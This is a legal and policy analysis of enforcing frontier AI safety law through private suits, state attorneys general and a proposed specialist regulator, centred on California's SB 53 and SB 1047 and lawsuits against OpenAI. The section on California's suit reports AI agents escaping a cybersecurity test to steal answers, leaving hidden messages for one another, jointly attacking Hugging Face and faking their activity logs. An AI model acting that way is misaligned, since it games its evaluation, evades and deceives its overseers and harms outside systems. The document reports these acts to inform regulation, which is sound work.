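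The injunction would also be difficult to apply. A new model might be better than its predecessor at mathematics and worse at hacking, and the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable". The same question would arise if the model were cheaper to run but no better at any single task, because its owner could use many more copies at once. A narrower order would be easier to justify and supervise. For example, a court could stop a company from running agents with internet access until it had fixed the fault behind the July escape.

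Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled.

### Laws that let uninjured people sue

A state legislature could avoid the argument about diverted staff time by letting anyone sue. California voters did this for toxic chemicals in 1986 by passing Proposition 65. A business with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. Any person may sue "in the public interest" over a missing warning, without having bought the product or been exposed to the chemical.

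The procedure resembles an environmental citizen suit, including the 60 days' notice. Since 2001 the plaintiff has also needed a certificate of merit confirming that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the evidence. A court can order the business to comply and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty and can usually recover legal fees. A business that argues the exposure is too small to matter has to prove it.

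These incentives produce a lot of enforcement. Private parties sent more than 5,000 notices in 2024, up from roughly 4,000 the year before, according to the California attorney general's records. Notices are not lawsuits, but that is still far more than the 11 or so citizen suits brought against private parties each year under the Clean Water Act. In 2018, businesses paid about $35 million in more than 800 private settlements, and roughly three-quarters of that went to legal fees and costs.

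Proposition 65 has also changed products. In 2012, after California listed a chemical in caramel colouring as a carcinogen, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had their suppliers alter the colouring to avoid a cancer warning on their drinks. No court had yet decided whether the drinks were dangerous.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let uninjured people sue under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which allows anyone "aggrieved" by a violation to claim at least $1,000. A theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without the written consent that the Act requires, but nobody had stolen or misused the print. The court held that the boy was aggrieved because the park had violated his rights, and that he did not have to wait for further harm before suing. It noted that private suits were the Act's only means of enforcement.

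Goldberg and Hansen report that cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after, and then to more than 200. White Castle, a restaurant chain that scanned the fingerprints of 9,500 workers, could have owed $17 billion because each scan counted as a separate violation. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to a single recovery.

They also cite a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which found that the average payout was $506 for plaintiffs and $11.5 million for lawyers. This is misleading because it compares one person's share with the lawyers' fees for an entire class. A payment of $506 is quite generous for someone who has suffered no financial loss.

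One of the Illinois cases is an encouraging precedent for AI. Clearview AI had built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs copied from the internet. The American Civil Liberties Union and several other groups sued it in a Chicago state court. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private businesses anywhere in the United States access to its database. The plaintiffs did not have to show that Clearview had misidentified anyone.

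In a Clearview-style case, everyone in the photographs can say that the company used their face. A promise to test an AI model for weapons capabilities protects everyone equally, so Proposition 65 is the closer analogy, because plaintiffs can sue under it without a personal connection to the breach. No state has yet applied that approach to frontier AI.

### The fight over private suits in state AI laws

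Goldberg and Hansen want states to keep it that way. They argue that lawyers paid by results look for technical mistakes that are easy to prove, while a public official can investigate first, overlook an honest mistake and save penalties for companies that deserve them. They cite California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta reported in 2021 that 75 per cent of the companies that received a notice from his office under the state's privacy law had corrected the problem. Both work for Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies against this kind of suit, but that does not make the Illinois case counts wrong.

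State legislators have mostly agreed with them. Oklahoma and Rhode Island considered private suits over AI discrimination in 2024 but did not adopt them. In 2025, Vermont legislators began work on an AI bill by removing its private right of action. The state's governor had vetoed a data privacy bill the year before, partly because even a limited right to sue would have made Vermont "more hostile than any other state to many businesses". California's chatbot law, SB 243, does allow private suits, but only after an injury.

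Some of Goldberg and Hansen's objections apply less to frontier AI. Many of their examples involve small firms that settled because they could not afford to fight. The heaviest duties in the state AI laws apply only to very large companies, which can pay for a defence. Only a handful of companies are that large, so a law firm could not send thousands of similar notices to different businesses.

The paper also argues for limiting public enforcement, so that using AI would lead to penalties or other relief only if someone used it maliciously and caused "specific, identifiable harm". Under that rule, even an attorney general could do nothing about a skipped weapons test until the weapon had hurt someone. The paper's assurance that injured people can already sue is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, but it offers little protection against an accident that could kill thousands.

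The main argument for private suits is that public officials may not act. An attorney general's office may have more urgent cases, or hesitate to challenge an important local employer. If only one official can enforce a duty, a developer only has to worry about that official's priorities. Private plaintiffs are harder to predict, and someone who hears about a breach from an employee can sue without anyone's permission.

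More plaintiffs would not necessarily improve enforcement, though. Proposition 65 works on such a large scale partly because anyone can buy a product and have a laboratory test it. An outsider cannot as easily check whether an AI developer ran an internal test. Unless the law also required developers to publish detailed test records, private plaintiffs would probably concentrate on late reports and missing web pages, as Goldberg and Hansen fear.

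A state could reduce that risk by limiting private suits to injunctions and requiring plaintiffs to notify the attorney general first and file a certificate from a qualified AI evaluator. It could allow legal fees only in cases about important breaches, such as a missing test, and not for a report that was two days late. But developers write the promises that plaintiffs would enforce. If any resident could sue over a broken commitment, developers' lawyers would have a strong reason to make the next framework vaguer, unless the state set a minimum list of tests that every framework must include.

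## What can a state attorney general do without an injured victim?

A state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking state law even if the breach has not harmed anyone. The office can ask a judge for penalties and, under some laws, for an order that changes how the developer works. An attorney general mostly avoids the trouble private plaintiffs have with standing, but still has to find the breach, prove it, and decide that it deserves the office's limited time. In 2026 Florida, California and other states sued OpenAI. California's case is the closest so far to enforcing a frontier safety duty, and it relies on laws much older than SB 53.

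### Why the state needs no victim

When an attorney general enforces state law, the state is the plaintiff. A government has its own interest in making people obey its laws, and a breach damages that interest even when no individual has suffered a loss. For the same reason, a prosecutor can charge a drunk driver who hit nobody. In *Stevens*, the qui tam case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that breaking a government's laws injures its sovereignty.

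A state suing in its own courts does not have to meet Article III's standing requirements, which bind only federal courts, so its legislature can name the official who may sue. When California's voters restricted private suits under the state's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, they left the attorney general's powers alone. A developer would also struggle to move the case to federal court. Defendants can often remove a dispute between citizens of different states, but the Supreme Court decided in the nineteenth century that a state is not a citizen of any state.

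### The laws a state can use

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, and the case does not require proof of harm. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework. SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, would have largely reserved penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

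To win a case against the developer that skipped its promised weapons test, the attorney general would need the published framework and proof, perhaps from an employee, that nobody ran the test. Winning would bring only money, not an order to run the test.

The UCL can fill that gap because it lets a judge order a company to stop an unlawful practice, and breaking SB 53 should count as one. District attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities can also use the UCL, so enforcement does not depend on one official. A public plaintiff can also collect up to $2,500 per violation. That is far less than $1 million, but violations can multiply quickly. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each brochure or other piece of marketing,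 and the appeals court upheld the penalty for roughly 240,000 of them. The state had to show that the marketing was likely to deceive people, not that it had misled any particular doctor or patient.

If a developer advertised that it tested every model for weapons capabilities but skipped a test, it might owe far more in penalties for the advertisements than for the skipped test. A developer that made no such public claims would face less legal risk.

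A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as a road or a river. California's 1872 Civil Code lets a private person sue over one only if it is "specially injurious" to that person, but a public official does not need a special injury. Catastrophic risks are widely shared, which makes it harder for any one person to sue but easier for the state to call them a public nuisance.

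The remedy is abatement, which means removing the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten California cities and counties won a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for indoor use decades earlier. The companies had to pay to find and remove lead paint in homes built before 1951. The money was for protecting children still living in those homes, not for compensating people the paint had already poisoned. The companies later settled for $305 million.

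Other courts have been less willing to extend nuisance law. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer does not control its products after selling them. A developer that had released a model for anyone to download could make the same argument. That argument would be weak for a developer whose own agents broke into someone else's computers during its own tests. Skipping a test would probably not be a nuisance by itself, because the state would need evidence that the model threatened the public.

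Attorneys general also supervise charities, which gives them a power over OpenAI that they do not have over other developers. OpenAI began as a charity, and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. A petition that the San Francisco Foundation published, addressed to the attorney general, cites a 1999 California case for the rule that the attorney general is "authorized and required" to make sure a charity uses its assets for its charitable purposes. The state does not have to find a donor or anyone else who was hurt by the misuse of those assets.

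In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, reviewed the plan. That September they wrote to OpenAI's board about how its products affected users, especially children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). They let the restructuring go ahead in October in return for several commitments. Under these commitments, a safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can require the company to halt a model's release, and directors deciding questions of safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

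These commitments cover the decision to release a model, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which is based on Politico's reporting, describes California's agreement as binding. If OpenAI dissolved the committee or ignored its order to halt a release, the state would have a strong case before anyone had used the model. Its case would be much weaker if the committee reviewed a dangerous model and approved it, because the agreement gives the committee the power to halt releases without dictating how to use it. The committee's members are also directors of OpenAI's nonprofit.

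Someone has to check that OpenAI keeps to its agreement. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine whether the foundation is following the agreement and is independent enough to oversee the company. No charity controls Anthropic, Google or Meta, so the states could not demand similar commitments from them in this way.

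### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test, and they were trying to steal the answers. They exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then left secret messages for one another on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

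The agents took roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

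Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November, four days after the four nonprofits sued, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group in the same San Francisco court. His suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack, according to BBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

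Bonta accuses OpenAI under the UCL of misleading the public about its safety practices. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI promised to run its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it instead removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Headwaters Wire reports that he also accuses OpenAI of not building the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published plan for managing dangerous capabilities.

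Bonta claims that OpenAI's tests are a nuisance because they endanger any computer connected to the internet. He cites similar attacks, discovered later, on code databases, public information websites and foreign health records. Agents also got administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

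The state wants an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. It also wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up its profits from the practices. The total penalty would depend on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If each of the 17,600 hostile actions were, it would be $88 million. The state could instead count misleading statements, as it did in the pelvic mesh case. Disgorgement may be hard to calculate because the agents were running on experimental models, and it is unclear what OpenAI earned by testing them carelessly.

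According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He said most of the cases OpenAI had found were of low severity and had little or no impact. He also pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. A judge can learn little from the figure of 80 incidents unless the state can show how many were serious.

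Other companies' failures are a weak defence to claims of deception or nuisance. But an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta, which have all said that their models staged similar attacks. An attorney general has to sue each developer separately, or hope that a win against one will persuade the others to change, whereas a regulator could set the same containment rules for all of them at once.

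The suit could also discourage companies from being candid. Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI's own disclosures and from outside researchers it gave access to, and Bonta now uses the company's admission of 80 incidents against it. Another developer's lawyers might decide it is safer to investigate less and publish nothing. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents from his office, and if a state never sued over what a company disclosed, companies could gain immunity just by publishing an account of what happened. Mandatory reporting would be a better solution, because developers could not choose whether to disclose.

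Hugging Face is an obvious victim, so California's case is not really a test of whether a state can act before any harm. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has separately sued OpenAI over the same intrusion under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit. Bonta hopes to prevent something much worse, such as an attack on a power grid or a hospital, and the July intrusion will help him show that the danger is real. An attorney general with only a skipped test as evidence would have a harder time with the nuisance claim, though not necessarily with a claim that the developer had lied about testing.

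### Why the state did not rely on SB 53 penalties

The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances, but not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta seeks the UCL's $2,500 penalty rather than SB 53's $1 million. He could still argue that OpenAI violated the UCL by breaking SB 53. But *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes him describing the case as one to enforce consumer protection laws and abate a nuisance.

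The duty to report incidents was probably not much use to the attorney general. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Because nobody was killed or injured, the most plausible category of reportable incident was a model deceiving its developer. Agents that faked their logs might seem to qualify, since OpenAI was testing their hacking skill and not trying to provoke deception. But the state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

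OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but later asked California to expand it. The company wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information, a description that fits what happened to Hugging Face.

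It is harder to explain why Bonta did not seek a penalty for breach of OpenAI's framework, since he alleges that the company failed to follow its own policies. Perhaps the promise about monitoring was too loosely worded, or did not clearly concern catastrophic risk. He may also want documents OpenAI has not handed over, and could try to add the claim later. Or he may have thought the claim wasn't worth the trouble, since the penalty for a single violation is at most $1 million and the older laws already let him ask for an injunction.

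The first major suit over a frontier developer's safety practices does not seek the penalties that California created for such developers in SB 53. That is discouraging for anyone who hoped the law would be the main way to police them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

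In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an allegation that was much closer to a pure breach of SB 53. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The watchdog argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI read its promise as covering only models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied.

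Bonta has not announced any action over that release. His office may have accepted OpenAI's reading or never investigated, and outsiders cannot tell which. The dispute also shows how much a framework's wording matters, because when a promise has two plausible readings, the developer that wrote it will prefer the one that requires less.

### Florida's request to halt new models

On 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. He brought ten counts and sought damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). He accused the defendants of encouraging self-harm and violence through ChatGPT, making children dependent on it, and assuring the public that it was safe. Like Bonta, he relied on a consumer protection law and public nuisance, but he sued mainly over people whom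 ChatGPT had allegedly already harmed.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would go much further. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants OpenAI to stop developing new models unless they have independent safety guardrails, and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. He cites the attack on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites.

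Uthmeier also uses OpenAI's calls for regulation against it. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast", he wrote in the motion. OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models three days before the motion, but it ended the pause on 1 October. No ruling on the motion had emerged by early December.

A Florida judge reading the motion may wonder what new models have to do with a case about ChatGPT, and would also have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail and who should approve it. Florida at least avoids the argument about diverted staff time that the four nonprofits face in California, because the state does not have to show that it lost money.

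By October, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Boone reports that they accuse it of hurting children, giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Kentucky has brought a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to young users, including two suicides described in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

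These cases show that attorneys general are willing to take on AI companies, but they provide less evidence about whether the same officials would act on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. A grieving parent's testimony is much more persuasive than proof that a test report is missing, and voters can understand what went wrong in the parent's case without a technical explanation.

### Staff and investigative powers

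California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, has more than 5,000 employees and an annual budget of about $1.3 billion. Few private plaintiffs could match that, but most of the money goes to work such as criminal appeals, forensic laboratories and defending state agencies. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight of the department's lawyers besides Bonta. Most states have much smaller offices, and none of them could easily outspend a leading AI company.

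States can act together. After the July attack, 15 of them demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The best-known precedent is the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. But by then smoking had been killing people for decades, and the states were largely trying to recover what they had spent treating smoking-related illness.

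An attorney general, unlike a worried resident, can demand documents before filing a suit. Bonta obtained little this way. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. By suing, he gains the right to demand evidence under a judge's supervision, but OpenAI can contest those demands too.

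A state can investigate questions that invited researchers cannot. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, examined the July attack with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The groups also agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. These are among the most important questions in Bonta's case, and OpenAI cannot rule them out simply by refusing permission.

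Subpoenas are useful only if the attorney general's office suspects that something is wrong. Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it, but nobody outside a developer would notice that it had skipped a test. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* predicts that California's authorities will depend on whistleblowers to learn whether companies are following SB 53. The law requires the attorney general to publish an anonymised summary of whistleblowers' reports every year, but the state's power to sue is of little use unless an employee takes the risk of coming forward.

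Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. The lead paint case took 19 years from filing to settlement, and the pelvic mesh case took about six years to get through the appeals court. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year. An attorney general who wants to keep an untested model off the market therefore has to win a temporary order, which means convincing a judge before the state has seen much of the evidence. Without that order, the lawsuit mostly serves to deter future breaches.

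### Technical expertise and outside lawyers

Bonta has started to hire people who understand the technology. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, reported plans for an AI expert and several "investigative technologists". In February 2026 Bonta's office announced that it was building an AI oversight programme. A small team like this could probably establish that a developer had skipped a test or exaggerated its monitoring. It would have more trouble assessing whether a weapons test was good enough, and would probably need outside experts to explain that assessment to a judge.

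The same team also has to cover chatbots, privacy and discrimination, so it cannot work on frontier models full-time, as a specialist regulator could. An attorney general hires experts for a particular dispute, and when the dispute ends, much of what they learned may leave with them. That matters most for an injunction, because if Bonta wins one, somebody will have to decide what secure testing looks like, check that OpenAI is doing it, and revise the rules when its next models escape in a new way. A settlement could assign this job to an independent monitor paid by OpenAI.

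States can also hire private law firms, and often pay them a share of the money they win. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), which arose from the lead paint litigation, the California Supreme Court allowed this in a public nuisance case as long as government lawyers stayed in control. This lets a small office sue a large company without paying legal fees in advance, but it works only when there is a lot of money to win. A firm that received a fifth of a $1 million SB 53 penalty would earn $200,000, which might not cover its expert witnesses' fees, and it would earn nothing from an order requiring the company to run a test.

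Government lawyers can have similar incentives. In *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014), the law professors Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argued that public enforcers often pursue large awards for reasons largely unrelated to deterring misconduct. Some offices keep part of what they recover. Even those that don't can gain a reputation for toughness, because large awards are easy to publicize. California reserves penalties under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) for consumer protection enforcement, so a large award can help pay for later cases.

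This would make a missed safety test an unattractive case. The penalty is small, the evidence is technical, and if the state prevents an accident, nobody will know. Bonta's suit suggests that this problem can be overcome, since the injunction could benefit the public more than the fines. But he sued OpenAI after an attack that had already made headlines around the world, when he could expect some public credit for doing so.

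### What elections do to the office

Voters choose the attorney general in 43 states, so most attorneys general can disagree with the governor without losing their jobs. In California, after the July attack, Governor Gavin Newsom's office defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated, and his emergency services officials said the attack was not reportable. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway. An agency head whom the governor could fire might have been more reluctant.

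Elections also affect which cases attorneys general find attractive and when they bring them. Florida and California both elected attorneys general on 3 November 2026. Uthmeier asked the court to halt new models five weeks before the vote, and Bonta sued 13 days after it. Neither date proves motive, and both men had ordinary reasons to act when they did. Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta a Democrat, so a developer cannot dismiss both suits as the work of one party.

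AI companies can spend money on politics as well as lawyers. In 2025 Meta set up a committee to spend tens of millions of dollars on state races in California. But some money from the industry goes to politicians who favor regulation. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have provided hundreds of thousands of dollars in support for the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, according to Mission Local. An attorney general might hesitate to sue a major employer, or might sue one company while employees of its competitors help fund the attorney general's own campaign.

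Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring only nine months before the attack. If OpenAI's safety committee turns out to have failed, he will have to explain why he trusted it. That could make him reluctant to look closely at the agreement or especially keen to enforce it. A future attorney general would have less to defend but could also drop the case, so a developer facing years of litigation has a strong reason to wait for the next election.

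## Why was California's Frontier Model Division dropped?

The Frontier Model Division was a specialist office that early versions of SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier AI safety bill, would have created to oversee developers. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed the division in August 2024 after Anthropic objected to its power to issue safety guidance and others complained about the overhead of a new agency. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill the following month. SB 53, the lighter law that California passed in 2025, assigned some of the division's work to existing agencies and left the rest unassigned.

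### A regulator that could not sue

In March 2024 the bill placed the division inside the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer systems. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the division would review developers' yearly certifications that they were following the law, issue safety guidance, accredit outside evaluators and publish anonymised reports of safety incidents. It would also advise the attorney general on possible violations, but could not itself fine or sue a developer.

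At first, the bill required a developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model to follow all of the division's guidance. Legislators amended the bill ten times in all, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), and by July a developer only had to "consider" the guidance.

In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed moving the division to the Government Operations Agency, the Department of Technology's parent body. A new five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise the division. The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and legislative leaders would choose the other two. From 2027 the division could also change the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law.

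The July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have made a skipped safety test much easier to find. It required each developer to send the division a full safety plan that named specific tests. It also required a senior executive to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury and to describe the testing behind that certification. An official could have compared the two documents and noticed a missing test, which the executive could have hidden only by committing perjury. Under SB 53, the state will probably learn of a skipped test only if an employee reports it.

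The division would have been fairly cheap. In May 2024, the Department of Technology expected to spend over $7 million setting it up and over $9 million a year after that, with 24 permanent staff, according to the fiscal analyses in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Those figures also covered CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research. In August, the Government Operations Agency estimated that the division and its board alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

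Developers would have paid fees to cover these costs, but the division could have spent the money only with the Legislature's approval. If five companies had split $10 million in costs equally, each would have paid $2 million. That is 2 per cent of the $100 million in computing costs at which the bill began to cover a newly trained model.

Staffing the office would have been harder than funding it. The Department of Technology warned that private employers often paid AI specialists two or three times as much as the state, and also offered shares. It therefore budgeted heavily for outside consultants, who could have supplied expertise quickly, but some would presumably have wanted work from the developers too.

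### What changed in August 2024

The amendments came after the bill's hearing in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener had removed the division because of worries about "excessive institutional overhead". Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The Government Operations Agency would take over three of the division's powers: adjusting the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The agency's rules for auditors would be binding, while the division could only have offered advice.

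The final text that the California Legislature passed kept the board and expanded it to nine members. The board had to approve the agency's rules and guidance before they took effect. The new seats included seats for experts in AI safety, in cybersecurity, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Members could not hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated, or take instructions from anyone. But whoever appointed a member could dismiss them at any time, and the governor appointed five of the nine.

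Under the amended bill, developers would send their yearly statements and incident reports to the attorney general, who could also demand the full safety plan. Developers would no longer face a perjury charge for a false statement. Wiener's office argued that accountability would hardly suffer, since the attorney general had always been the one who would sue. The attorney general would indeed have brought the lawsuits, but the division's main value lay in finding violations. The amended bill gave the attorney general no technical staff to read the filings.

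The amendments also changed what the attorney general could win. Under the July version, a developer that broke the law faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost for a first violation, or $10 million for a model with a computing cost of $100 million, even if nobody was hurt. The final bill kept this scale but limited it to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It also included smaller penalties that did not depend on harm, but these applied only to cloud computing companies, auditors, and developers that retaliated against whistleblowers.

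The final version made injunctions easier to get by dropping the July version's condition that the model had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. Calvin pointed out, though, that California judges grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. So if a developer had skipped a promised weapons test, the attorney general probably could not have collected a penalty but could have asked a judge to order the test. SB 53 instead allows a penalty of up to $1 million but no injunction.

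### Were the objections right?

The most influential objection came from Anthropic (2024), which wrote to legislators on 23 July offering to support the bill if they amended it. In a second letter in August, Anthropic said one of its central concerns had been the division's "prescriptive guidance, reinforced by pre-harm enforcement". It considered such guidance too inflexible for an early-stage technology, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Officials might require the wrong test, and the attorney general might then punish a company for using a better one.

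Later events give this argument some support. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during OpenAI's own testing, before any release. Guidance from 2025 might well have focused on what to check before a model's public release, and the bill would not have required the division to review that guidance until 2027.

Leaving the rules to developers has not worked especially well either. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about the meaning of a safety promise that OpenAI itself had written. State guidance on safeguards for models with advanced hacking abilities would have given the attorney general a standard that no developer had drafted. Anthropic would have been regulated, so it had an obvious interest in flexible rules, but that does not make its worry unreasonable. A later analysis for the California Legislature quotes the International AI Safety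 Report on the same dilemma: early measures may prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting "could leave society unprepared".

The amendments did not fully satisfy Anthropic, because the Government Operations Agency could still issue guidance and now had binding power over auditors. Even so, Anthropic wrote in its August letter that several parts of the bill could "meaningfully improve" the prevention of serious risks.

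A broader objection was that a new regulator would look for things to regulate. Critics such as the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy analyst Dean Ball made versions of this argument, and others feared that guidance about catastrophes would gradually expand to cover misinformation. The bill left some room for such expansion, because its definition of critical harm included weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by autonomous models and other "grave harms" of comparable severity.

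The division never existed, so nobody can say how it would have acted. But states have expanded their enforcement against AI companies without one. Attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance laws, which are much broader than SB 1047. Dropping the division left more of the work on AI safety to judges and to lawyers using general laws. The critics could fairly reply that an attorney general has to persuade a judge in each case, whereas an agency can influence a whole industry by issuing a single document.

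The objection about cost looks weaker now. California faced a budget deficit in the tens of billions of dollars, but the division would have cost at most $10 million a year. In 2025 legislators considered SB 69, a bill to build AI expertise inside the state's Department of Justice. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the department expected to need 28 staff and $7 million a year. A small team of specialists would therefore cost about the same in either place.

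### What a specialist might have caught

The main argument for the division was that someone with technical knowledge should check developers' claims about themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that those companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

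The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for this argument. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report an incident within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt, when a model's unrequested autonomous action or the failure of important controls demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of a catastrophe, but the division's specialists would have considered the question. Under SB 53, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

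A reporting duty would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. But OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If it had noticed and reported even a few of those cases as they happened, a competent official at the division could have asked before July what was wrong with OpenAI's test environments.

Supporters also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, but the bill gave the division less power to update them than it seemed to. The bill covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both a computing threshold and a cost threshold. The division could change the computing threshold, but only the Legislature could change the cost threshold, which was $100 million adjusted for inflation. As computing became cheaper, developers could have trained increasingly capable models for less than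 that. The division could have exempted more models by raising the computing threshold, but lowering it would not have brought in a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train.

### The veto

Opposition to the bill grew even as amendments weakened it. The Senate had approved it 32 to 1 in May, when the bill still included the division. In late August, after the amendments, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor.

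Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that he was concerned about which models it covered. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on large models even when used for simple, low-risk tasks.

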